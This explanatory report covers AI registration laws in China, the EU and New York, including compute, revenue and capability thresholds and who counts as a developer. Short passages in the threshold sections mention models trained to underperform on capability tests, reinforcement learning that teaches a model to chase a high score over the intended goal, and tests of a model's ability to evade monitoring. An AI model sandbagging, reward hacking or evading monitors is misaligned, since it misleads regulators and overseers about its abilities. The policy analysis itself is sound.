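# Registration of advanced AI developers, models and computing power: who must register and how regulators decide

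## What registration is and how it came to be applied to AI

Registration is a legal duty to give a public authority identifying information and to keep it current. Those who register may carry on their business without waiting for the authority's approval. Governments keep registers of companies, securities brokers, medical devices, chemicals and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. In this decade, some have begun to apply the same method to artificial intelligence (AI), mostly to the few companies that build the most capable AI models, the large programs behind products such as ChatGPT. Developers train such a model by running enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs improve. China, the European Union and the US state of New York all have a registration law for AI, or something close to one, but their laws differ on what triggers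 the duty, who must register and what the authority may do with a filing.

### What a register gives a regulator

Company registration shows the mechanism in its simplest form. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), a detailed proposal for national registers of AI models, points out that a company must name an agent who can accept legal papers on its behalf. A lawsuit or public enforcement action begins with the delivery of those papers, so recording a name and address allows a court to reach the company.

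AI had no equivalent when the idea first gained attention. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, complained that policymakers knew only what companies chose to disclose about the new models. Outsiders could not be sure who was training a more powerful one. With a register, an authority would know which developers are active and whom to contact when something goes wrong. It would also know whom a later rule would affect. A legislature considering compulsory audits for models above some size, for example, needs to know whether the rule would cover four companies or forty.

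McKernon and colleagues list later rules that a register could support, including incident reports tied to particular models, outside evaluations, restricted access to the most powerful models, and licences. They deny that their register is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, though a developer who reads the list may doubt this. Their better defence is that rules will come in some form anyway, and that an authority with good information can target them more narrowly.

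Hadfield and colleagues also claim that registration will separate scrupulous companies from the rest, since honest companies will register and those that don't will deserve a closer look from law enforcement. They concede that most or all of the compliance will come from people who mean no harm. This sorting works only if the authority already knows that an unregistered developer exists, which a register can't reveal because it lists only those who have registered.

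Registration also has drawbacks. McKernon and colleagues warn that it puts trade secrets and hazardous technical details in one place, creates paperwork for developers and regulators, and is likely to produce useless entries unless developers face some penalty for ignoring the requirement.

### Registration, notification and licence

People often call any contact between a company and its regulator "registration", but the kinds of contact differ in ways that matter a good deal to the company. The differences are clear in US medical device regulation, one of the examples in *AI Model Registries*, because a single manufacturer can face every kind of duty at once.

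A maker of heart valves registers its premises with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) each year and lists the devices it produces there. From this, the agency learns only that the company exists and what it makes. The FDA warns buyers that an entry in its registration database "does not denote approval, clearance, or authorization", and that sellers who advertise themselves as "FDA Registered" may be trying to mislead. If a valve fails and injures a patient, the manufacturer must report the failure. This is notification, a duty to tell the authority that a particular event has happened or is about to happen. Before the company may sell a new valve, it needs premarket approval, which the agency can refuse after examining the evidence. This is a licence, a permission that an authority may withhold, attach conditions to or withdraw.

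To tell whether a requirement is a registration, a notification or a licence, it is more reliable to look at what the authority may do after receiving the filing than at the requirement's official name. The FDA's *Overview of Device Regulation* lists "Premarket Notification" among the basic requirements, but a manufacturer that has to file one generally cannot sell the device until the agency clears it, which makes the requirement closer to a licence.

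McKernon and colleagues also distinguish licences from mandatory standards. Standards govern how a company conducts an activity, and an authority may enforce them after the product is on sale. A licence determines who may conduct the activity at all. McKernon and colleagues would leave both out of an AI register for now because they consider methods for testing the safety of AI models still immature.

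New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, requires registration rather than a licence, although its prohibition on unregistered developers resembles a licensing law. Its registration clause, in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), forbids any large developer to develop, deploy or operate one of the most powerful models in the state without a current disclosure statement on file and payment of its share of the regulator's costs. But the clause gives the regulator no power to reject a complete and truthful statement because it thinks the model is dangerous.

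The 2023 proposal by Hadfield and colleagues was closer to licensing than its modest language implied. It would have made it unlawful to deploy or use an unregistered model, and the minimum penalty for inadequate or deceptive disclosure would have been removal from the register. The authority could therefore, in effect, have withdrawn permission to use a model, though only for disclosure failures.

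The European Union requires developers of the most capable models to notify the European Commission. *Article 52* of the EU's AI Act gives them two weeks to do so from the day a model meets the legal condition for notification, or the day it becomes known that it will. The Commission publishes and updates a list of these models, which makes the result much like a register.

### The terms that the laws use

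Most of these regimes concern foundation models. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A chatbot model that can also write software and summarise contracts meets this definition, but a program that only reads X-rays would not. The EU uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for much the same thing.

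Lawmakers usually identify the most powerful of these by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation. A floating-point number is written as a string of digits with an exponent, as in scientific notation. The definition in the European Commission's *Article 3* covers any mathematical operation or assignment involving such numbers. New York also counts operations on whole numbers, so a developer cannot lower its count there by switching to integer arithmetic.

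FLOP is a total, like the distance a car has travelled. FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, is a speed, and it describes chips and data centres rather than models. The two are connected by simple multiplication:

training compute (FLOP) = sustained speed (FLOP/s) × training time (seconds)

A group of chips that sustains 10^19 operations per second (FLOP/s) needs 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to perform 10^26 operations (FLOP), the figure in New York's law. Chips ten times as fast would finish in under twelve days, but the model's training compute would be the same. People often confuse the two units, partly because writers shorten both to "FLOPs". The mistake can undermine a legal threshold, because a limit in FLOP applies to a completed training run, while a limit in FLOP/s applies to a machine, whether or not anyone trains a model on it. The European Commission's *General FAQ*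 uses 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of New York's figure, as a marker for whether a model that generates language, images or video counts as general-purpose.

New York's Act defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a frontier developer as anyone who trains one. The definition also covers a person who has begun training a model and intends to use that much computing power, so a company can fall under the Act before its model passes the threshold. Only large frontier developers have to register, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

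The EU's counterpart to the developer is the provider, defined as whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. A company that pays a contractor to build a model and then sells it under its own brand is therefore the provider.

"Deployer" is more confusing, because "deploy" means different things in EU and New York law. In EU law a deployer is an organisation or professional that uses an AI system under its own authority, such as a hospital that runs software to sort emergency patients. In New York, to deploy a frontier model means to make it available to a third party, which is ordinarily something the developer does. The same hospital in New York would be a customer rather than a deployer. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide for businesses, confirms that buying an ordinary AI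 application does not by itself bring a business under the developer requirements.

Compute providers are companies that rent out the computing power developers use to train and run their models. They may never build a model themselves, but they know who is renting large numbers of chips at once.

### Company, model, system or hardware

A register of AI can list companies, models, uses or hardware. New York's lists companies. The regulator publishes the names of the large frontier developers that have filed, and the filings mainly cover each company's identity, owners and contacts. The EU's list under Article 52 of the AI Act covers models. A separate EU database, for what the Act calls high-risk systems, covers AI used in particular areas, such as education, law enforcement, migration or the running of critical infrastructure. For hardware, the US executive order of October 2023 told companies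 to report very large computing clusters, which are sets of chips networked closely enough to work on one training run.

Regulators learn different things depending on what they register. Companies are few and fairly stable, so a company register is easy to maintain, but it reveals little about what each company has built. A model register has to settle when a new version counts as a new entry, because models multiply. OpenAI's GPT-3 was a family of eight models when it first appeared, and McKernon and colleagues count at least fifty that now go by that name. They suggest grouping versions into families and asking for a full new submission only when a version exceeds the best of its predecessors by something like 20 per cent in size, training compute or data.

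Registering AI systems by their use covers harms that a register of powerful models misses. A small model that decides university admissions can seriously harm the people it rejects, but a register based on training compute, measured in FLOP, would not include it. A register based on uses can in turn miss a very capable general model with no declared purpose. Hardware is useful to register because it is physical and exists before the model does, but an authority can know where the large clusters are without knowing what anyone is training on them.

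### From China's filings to New York's portal

The first significant register in this field, by the account of McKernon and colleagues, was a municipal one. A mayoral order of 2019 made New York City's agencies list the algorithmic tools that helped them to take decisions. National and state governments then turned to private developers:

- 2021: China announced a national register in its rules on recommendation algorithms and widened it with further provisions in 2022 and 2023. Providers whose algorithms generate content, or could sway public opinion or mobilise people, must file basic details and a self-assessment within ten days of publication. The purpose is mainly to manage the effect on public opinion.
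- July 2023: Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly published their proposal through the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington. They wanted confidential registration of models slightly above the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, with an office in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security in charge. Congress did not take it up.
- October 2023: President Biden's executive order on AI required developers to notify the federal government of models above 10^26 operations. When McKernon and colleagues wrote in September 2024, no existing model qualified.
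- January 2025: President Trump revoked the order.
- August 2025: the AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply on the 2nd, a year after the Act entered into force, as the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* records.
- December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act.
- March 2026: Hochul signed the final version, after negotiations with lawmakers. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary, this amendment brought in the computing and revenue thresholds, which match those of California's earlier law on frontier models.
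- November 2026: New York's registration portal opened on the 10th, Infobae reported, for use by companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

California's law, SB 53, had taken effect in January 2026. It requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not create a register of developers. New York borrowed California's definitions and added a register, run by a new office in its Department of Financial Services, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT).

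As of December 2026, the EU's notification duty and China's filing rules are binding. The European Commission dates the start of the AI Act's enforcement to 2 August 2026. New York's duty begins on 1 January 2027, and large developers are supposed to have registered by then. The EU's register of high-risk systems will come later, because an amending regulation postponed the obligations for such systems in July. Those for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include education and law enforcement, now start on 2 December 2027. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amending regulation in full. The Carnegie registry was never created, and Biden's order, the only one of these regimes that covered hardware, is no longer in force.

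## Choosing what triggers the duty: computing power, money or capability

Every registration law needs a trigger, the fact that brings a developer, a model or a computing cluster under the duty. Ideally the trigger would be danger itself, so that the law covered everyone whose model could cause serious harm and nobody else. But nobody can measure danger directly, least of all in a model that does not exist yet. Drafters therefore pick something they can measure and hope that it tracks the danger closely enough. Leaving aside triggers based on a system's use or on hardware, they have had these to choose from:

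| Trigger | What it measures | When it can be known | Who can check it | How it errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used to train a model | Roughly before training, closely afterwards | The developer, and the company that rents out the chips | Leaves out efficient models, includes large harmless ones |
| Revenue | Sales by the company and its affiliates | After the year ends | Auditors and tax authorities | Leaves out well-funded laboratories with few customers |
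| Research spending | Effort put into building models | From budgets in advance, from accounts later | Auditors, once the law defines which spending counts | Leaves out developers who reach similar results cheaply |
| Measured capability | What the model can do | During and after training | Skilled testers with access to the model | Leaves out models whose abilities the tests fail to reveal |
| Compute and revenue together | A large model at a large company | When both figures are known | As for each | Leaves out anyone below either line |

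### The thresholds in force

The EU has two thresholds, both measured in training compute. The lower one, 10^23 FLOP, helps to identify general-purpose models. The European Commission chose it because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on a large data set. The threshold is only a guide, since a model above it may not count as general-purpose if it lacks generality, and a versatile model below it may still qualify.

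The higher threshold, 10^25 FLOP, triggers the duty to notify. The legal test is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the AI Act presumes that any general-purpose model above the threshold meets it. The developer can try to rebut this presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold.

New York and California set their threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and add the $500 million revenue test for large developers. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a smaller company that trains a frontier model does not have to register, but it must still publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about serious safety incidents.

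The 10^26 threshold appeared in President Biden's executive order and again in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that no finding in the technical literature shows models of that size to be especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Most of the bill's supporters defended the number as a rough way to capture whatever came after GPT-4 and its contemporaries. The most advanced models in 2024 fell between 10^25 and 10^26, so the EU's threshold of 10^25 covered the best existing models, while the American threshold would apply only to the next generation.

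### The case for compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of compute as a trigger. Its argument begins with scaling laws, the pattern that models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors, measured as "loss". Lower loss tends to go with greater ability, and greater ability with greater risk, because a criminal can do more with a capable model and more people come to rely on it.

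Each of these links is only approximate. An ability can appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly, and the danger it poses depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is therefore a "very crude proxy for risk", but they prefer it for its practical advantages.

A law that uses computing power as the trigger can require a filing before the model exists, because developers plan large training runs in detail and know roughly how many operations they will take. The company that rents out the chips can confirm the total without seeing the training data or the model's design. With a given training method, a developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold gets a weaker model, whereas a developer can deliberately fail a capability test without losing the ability being tested. Training costs also rise with compute, so a high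 threshold leaves out most universities and small companies. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that chip rental would cost about $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and about $70 million for a run of 10^26.

They would use compute only as a first filter. A model above the compute threshold would come to the regulator's attention, and tests would then determine which safeguards its developer needs. Other regulators also use thresholds to decide what needs closer scrutiny. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether contaminants exceed some concentration, and studies the site more closely only if they do. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users.

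Heim and Koessler add that, other things being equal, stricter requirements should have higher thresholds. If so, a light duty such as registration should have a low threshold. A developer who registers unnecessarily has wasted some time on paperwork and perhaps a fee, but if the law leaves out a developer who matters, the authority may never hear of that developer. By this reasoning, 10^26 is a high threshold for registration. New York's legislators were free to set a lower one for registration alone, though they might answer that the same definition also governs heavier duties, such as writing and following a safety framework.

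### Hooker's objection and the evidence since 2024

Sara Hooker, in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), questions whether training compute is a good proxy for risk at all and warns that thresholds based on it may quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that the paper lacks nuance about the purpose of such thresholds and misdescribes the regulations that use them. But they also regard compute as a poor proxy. The usefulness of thresholds therefore depends heavily on how fast the proxy gets worse, and Heim and Koessler expected any change to be gradual.

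Reasoning models were the first serious test of thresholds based on training compute. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to work through a problem before answering. Such a model performs better when it has more computing power and time for each question, but the computing power it uses to answer doesn't count as training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider it almost certain that the smaller version, o1-mini, was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, yet it beat many leading models at coding and mathematics. Its successor, o3-mini, matched the full-sized o1 in those subjects within months.

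Heim and Koessler allowed for improvements made after pretraining, the main training run, but thought them unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling. OpenAI's record up to late 2025 fits that expectation poorly. The blogger thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, using the company's own data, that pretraining improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress came from later training and the move to reasoning models.

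Falling computing prices and better training methods affect a fixed compute threshold differently. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys from machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. If that trend held, their $70 million training run would cost about $36 million two years later. More companies could then afford to build a model above the threshold, but the model would be no more dangerous than before. Better training methods do change the danger associated with a given amount of compute, because they let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. A model trained with the threshold amount of compute therefore becomes more capable over time.

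The best evidence on this second point came on 4 December 2026, when Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. A report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, adds that some used far fewer. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and warned that a trigger of 10^26 alone can leave out capable models. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, which makes the recommendation easier to trust, though a company also benefits from advertising its efficiency.

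This weakens New York's register less than it weakens the duties that attach to individual models. A company with enough revenue has to register as soon as it trains, or starts to train, a single model above the threshold, however many of its other models fall below. McCandlish refers only to "most" models, so a company could still have one above it. But the company need not publish the state's release report for a powerful model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations.

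Distillation further weakens the link between compute and capability. A developer who distils a model trains it on the outputs of a stronger one, and so has less to discover independently. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely. Distillation accounts for only part of that difference, which also comes from adopting efficiency gains that American laboratories have already proven, training on the same specialised data sets and stealing secrets. A compute threshold based on the leader's training run will be too high for developers who learn from the leader.

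Counts of models above each threshold are of limited use because laboratories usually keep their training compute secret. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler found no model officially reported above 10^26. They found one model, Inflection-2, whose developer had reported it above 10^25. Outsiders had estimated that several more, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, were also above 10^25, and possibly a handful of others were too. Heim and Koessler expected the higher threshold to capture future models. McCandlish's disclosure shows that a leading company could advance the frontier for much of 2026 with models below that threshold.

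Hooker was right that compute thresholds would become outdated, and the threshold of 10^26 operations has done so faster than Heim and Koessler foresaw. Compute can still serve as a first filter, but the threshold needs to be lower. In response to its own figures, Anthropic recommended 10^25 rather than abandoning compute as a measure.

### Measuring capability instead

A law could try to base the duty to register on a model's ability itself, instead of using compute as a stand-in. The two common kinds of test are benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions that allow comparison between models, and red-teaming, which is open-ended probing, often by specialists, for particular dangerous abilities. A regulator can learn more about risk from either one than from compute.

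Capability is still an awkward trigger. Nobody can test a model before training it, so the duty would begin late. Failing to find an ability doesn't prove that the model lacks it, and small changes in the wording of a question can greatly change the answers. Developers can choose favourable tests, or train a model to do badly on the tests used to decide whether the duty applies. Worse, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, a company has a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings it under regulation.

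Heim and Koessler also considered "effective compute", which adjusts training compute for improvements in method. If a new algorithm needs 10^25 operations to match what an older one achieved with 4 × 10^25, its effective compute is 4 × 10^25. This measure would keep a threshold from becoming outdated as methods improve, but everyone would first have to agree on which performance to compare and at what stage of training. They advised regulators not to use it yet.

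In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a simpler measure. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* presents perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a common yardstick for developers. The model reads a passage one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of how surprising the real tokens turned out to be:

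loss = −(1/N) × sum of ln(probability given to each actual token), and perplexity = e^loss

N is the number of tokens. Loss is the same as log-perplexity, and lower is better. The loss of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 with GPT-3.5 to 0.91 with GPT-4. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37 per cent and GPT-4 about 40 per cent. A later model began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of 0.76, equivalent to a probability of about 47 per cent.

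Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know which. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. His proposal is voluntary, but a legislature could attach a filing duty to the same number.

Pachocki concedes that perplexity has several weaknesses. Laboratories measure it on different test data, it does not correspond to any task that people care about, and it does not capture improvements from reasoning. Nobody knows how low the score can go either, so near the bottom a tiny change might mean a large gain in intelligence. OpenAI also measured its published scores on its own internal code, so a regulator could not repeat the test without access to both the model and the data.

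Others objected on similar grounds. Google DeepMind researchers said that a low perplexity score does not prove accuracy, and Microsoft's AI chief said that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. The proposal did not name a first limit. It also did not specify who would verify that developers had met the conditions for going further, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

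The most damaging reply came from Anthropic's chief science officer. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It measures the model after pretraining, and reinforcement learning can then raise the model's abilities greatly without changing the score. Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or AECI, which combines results from many tests. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

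| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | AECI score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If the industry had agreed on a loss limit of 0.89, GPT-4.5 would have crossed it, but o3, the more capable model, would not. Loss also fails to track capability in Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which have almost identical losses but AECI scores of 130, 133 and 140. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that the AECI results come from different test set-ups, so the comparison is imperfect, but o3's 12-point lead over GPT-4.5 is hard to explain by those differences alone.

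The relation between loss and capability has since shifted the other way. Radar Digital also cites an estimate by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Progress in measured capabilities did not speed up to match. A legislature that set its threshold in terms of loss would therefore have the same problem as one that used compute, and would be less able to check the filings.

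Kaplan also warned that developers would learn to game a loss limit, and that limiting pretraining alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of the intended goal. He would combine tests of finished models with tests of their ability to evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI is speeding up research, outside auditors inside the laboratories, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next. A regulator could use these measures once it knew which companies to examine, but they are too elaborate for deciding whether a company has to register.

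### Covering companies by what they spend

Because compute is a weak trigger, Ball and Ramakrishnan would stop classifying models and instead regulate the companies that build the most powerful ones. They count five to ten such companies in the United States. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

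They compare AI developers with banks. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it changes little after it leaves the factory. A bank's products change constantly, and a failure in its procedures can make a sound product dangerous overnight, which is why much of the law applies to the bank itself. Similarly, if an AI developer guards a valuable training method carelessly and a hostile state steals it, the danger does not depend on how many operations were used to train any particular model. A developer might also run hundreds of small models together, each below the threshold, and obtain a system as dangerous as one large model.

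A company trigger should also need less updating than a compute threshold, since the list of leading companies changes more slowly than their models do.

One objection is that a developer could split its spending among subsidiaries to keep each below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be easy to notice in such a small industry. Their answer is convincing, and New York's law already adds affiliates' revenues together. Disputes over what counts as AI research seem more likely to cause trouble. The sample clause covers work intended to produce reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", and a company near the threshold would have an incentive to describe some of its work as less ambitious.

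Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well behind the leaders, beyond the reach of any spending threshold, and admit that they have no very good answer to it. They maintain that the leading companies would still need rules of their own, which is true but does not help a regulator find the others. The evidence on distillation makes this gap more pressing, because the developers who save the most money by following the leaders are the ones a spending test will tend to miss.

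They also describe hybrids, in which one model above 10^26 operations makes the duty apply to the whole company, either alone or combined with a spending test. New York's trigger is a hybrid that tests revenue instead of spending.

### Two cases near the line

The difference between revenue and spending matters most for a laboratory that has investors but few customers. Such a laboratory might have raised $4 billion, spend $1.2 billion a year on AI research and earn $60 million a year from an early product. If it trained a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 operations in 2027, that amount of computing power would make it a frontier developer in New York. The training would cost about $210 million at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices. But because its revenue is far below $500 million, the laboratory would not file a disclosure statement or appear on the state's list. The regulator might first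 hear from it after a serious incident, which the laboratory would have to report within 72 hours.

The laboratory would have to register if a company with $10 billion in sales controlled it, because the law would count their revenues together. An investor's revenue would not count if the investor did not control the laboratory. The test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so if the laboratory's revenue rose to $600 million during 2028, it would become a large frontier developer only in January 2029.

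Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause would have covered this laboratory from the year it planned to spend more than $1 billion. The EU's threshold would also cover it if it placed the model on the European market, because the notification duty has no revenue test. A drafter who wanted to keep New York's structure could close the gap by adding a research spending threshold as an alternative to the revenue threshold.

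A rule based only on compute can also make the opposite error and cover a model that is large but narrow. Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model on decades of satellite and ground measurements, and the model only forecasts temperature, wind and rain. The rule would require registration, and the regulator would have to read a filing that contained very little information about catastrophic risk. Biden's order came close to such a rule, since its technical conditions covered "any model" above 10^26 operations.

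New York's law avoids this because it covers only foundation models, and the weather model is not general enough to be one. The weather model also falls outside the EU's guideline for general-purpose models, because it doesn't generate language or turn text into images or video.

The generality test, however, excludes some narrow models that may be worth knowing about. Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and by July 2024 outside researchers estimated that one model had crossed it. New York's law has no equivalent, so a specialised biology model stays off the register whatever its size. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a compute threshold suits biology. Specialised biological tools need roughly a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, their quality depends heavily on data, and a threshold low enough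 to include them might cover a large number of laboratories.

### Changing the thresholds

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in 2024, describes thresholds as "often imperfect but necessary tools". It advises lawmakers to decide what they want a policy to achieve before choosing a threshold that serves that goal. It also calls for a way to replace the metric, because raising or lowering a compute threshold will not help once compute stops tracking what matters.

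It is unclear whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time. If better methods let developers build a given model with a third of the compute, a threshold of 10^25 operations would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10^24 to keep covering models of that ability. But a run of that size costs only about $2.3 million at 2024 prices, so the lower threshold would bring in start-ups and university groups and give the regulator more filings to read. Heim and Koessler also see reasons to raise the threshold, since experience may show that models just above it are harmless, or society may become better at defending itself against them.

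They mention an alternative threshold that would adjust automatically, staying at a fixed fraction of the training compute of the largest existing model, such as a tenth. The regulator would not have to keep revising it, but no developer could be sure where the threshold was while laboratories keep their figures secret.

In the EU, the Commission must amend the AI Act's thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and it may add other benchmarks and indicators. The Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for changes. Heim and Koessler find the reference to hardware ambiguous, since cheaper chips change how many developers can reach the threshold but not what a model above it can do. They also regret that the Act doesn't list better understanding of which models are risky as a reason.

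New York's legislature wrote both numbers, 10^26 and $500 million, into the statute. DIGIT, the office that runs the register, may make rules to implement the law and may consider additional reporting requirements, but the Act doesn't expressly let it change either number. It can recommend changes in a yearly report to the governor and legislative leaders, and the legislature would then have to pass an amendment. The first report is due in 2028, a year after the duty to register begins. Heim and Koessler thought regulators should review a compute threshold at least every couple of months.

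## Deciding who counts as the developer or operator

When a model crosses a threshold, it is not always obvious who has to file. One company may pay for the model, another may run the training, a third may own the chips and a fourth may sell the result. New York puts the duty on whoever trained the model. The EU puts it on whoever first supplies the model there under their own name. A company such as OpenAI, which trains and sells its own models, has the duty under both laws. The responsible party can differ between the two laws when the case involves contractors, joint ventures, firms that adapt other people's models, or laboratories that keep a model to themselves.

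| | New York: frontier developer | EU: provider |
|---|---|---|
| What brings someone under the law | Training a frontier model, or starting to | Placing a general-purpose model on the EU market under its own name |
| Who did the training | Decisive | Unimportant, if the provider had the model developed |
| Corporate group | Affiliates' revenue counts towards the $500 million | No revenue test |
| Link to the territory | Someone develops, deploys or operates the model at least partly in the state | The model reaches the EU market, wherever the provider is based |
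| Release to outsiders | Not needed | Needed, though some internal use counts as release |

### What the definitions cover

In the text published by the New York State Senate, New York's definition of a frontier developer begins with a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. "Person" covers individuals, companies, partnerships, joint ventures, associations, other non-governmental organisations and groups of persons acting in concert. A government laboratory that trained a frontier model would apparently fall outside the definition.

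An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under the same control, directly or through intermediaries. The Act does not specify how large a stake amounts to control. Affiliates matter only for the revenue test, so a parent company does not become a frontier developer just by owning one.

In the EU, who counts as the developer or operator depends on "placing on the market", which means making a model available in the EU for the first time. Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give examples, including a download, a phone app, a chatbot on a website, a copy on a customer's own machines, and access through an API (an interface through which customers' software sends requests to the model).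 The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

### Deploying and operating

New York bars unregistered large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model. Deploying means making the model available to third parties, unless they receive access mainly to develop or evaluate it. A laboratory therefore does not deploy its model by giving outside safety testers access to it.

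The Act does not define "operate". In ordinary usage the word would cover running a model for any purpose, including for the developer's staff, and would cover a cloud company that runs somebody else's model on its servers. But the prohibition applies only to large frontier developers, so a company that has never trained or started training a frontier model can operate one without registering.

The penalty clause is worded more loosely. It allows the regulator to fine "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" in New York without a current disclosure on file, and the Act never defines a large frontier model. A cloud company might reasonably worry that this wording covers it. But the clause refers to a disclosure filed "as required by this section", and the section requires one only from large frontier developers. The better reading is that only those developers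 can be fined, though DIGIT could usefully confirm this in its rules.

Tying the duty to register to training leaves a gap when a frontier model changes hands. The Act requires a registered developer to renew its statement when ownership of the model passes to someone else. If the buyer acquires the whole laboratory, the laboratory remains the developer and the buyer's revenue counts towards the threshold. But a buyer that acquires only the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, has not trained the model. Read literally, the Act does not require that buyer to register, even if it sells access to the model.

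The AI Act uses "operator" as a collective term for providers, deployers, importers, distributors, authorised representatives and product manufacturers. Of these, only the provider must notify the Commission of a powerful model.

### Groups, contractors and consortia

Suppose a company with $3 billion in annual revenue sets up a subsidiary, which has no revenue, to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. In New York, the subsidiary is a frontier developer because it did the training, and a large one because of its parent's revenue. If the parent ordered the training, it may be a developer too, because it arguably "initiated" the training. In the EU, the provider is whichever company places the model on the market under its own name.

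New York adds up affiliates' revenue but does not expressly add up their computing power. A group could try to exploit this by having one subsidiary train a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and another train it further with 6 × 10^25 more, so that neither uses 10^26 by itself. The regulator would answer that "person" includes a group acting in concert, and that the group used 1.2 × 10^26. This would not work in the EU either, because the guidelines treat further training on the provider's behalf as part of the same model.

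When a laboratory hires a contractor to train a model that the laboratory then sells, the laboratory is the provider under EU law. The position in New York is less clear, because the contractor "trained" the model, the laboratory plausibly "initiated the training", and each might say that the other "used" the computing power. The New York Act does not limit a model to one developer, so the cautious course is for both to register if both meet the revenue test.

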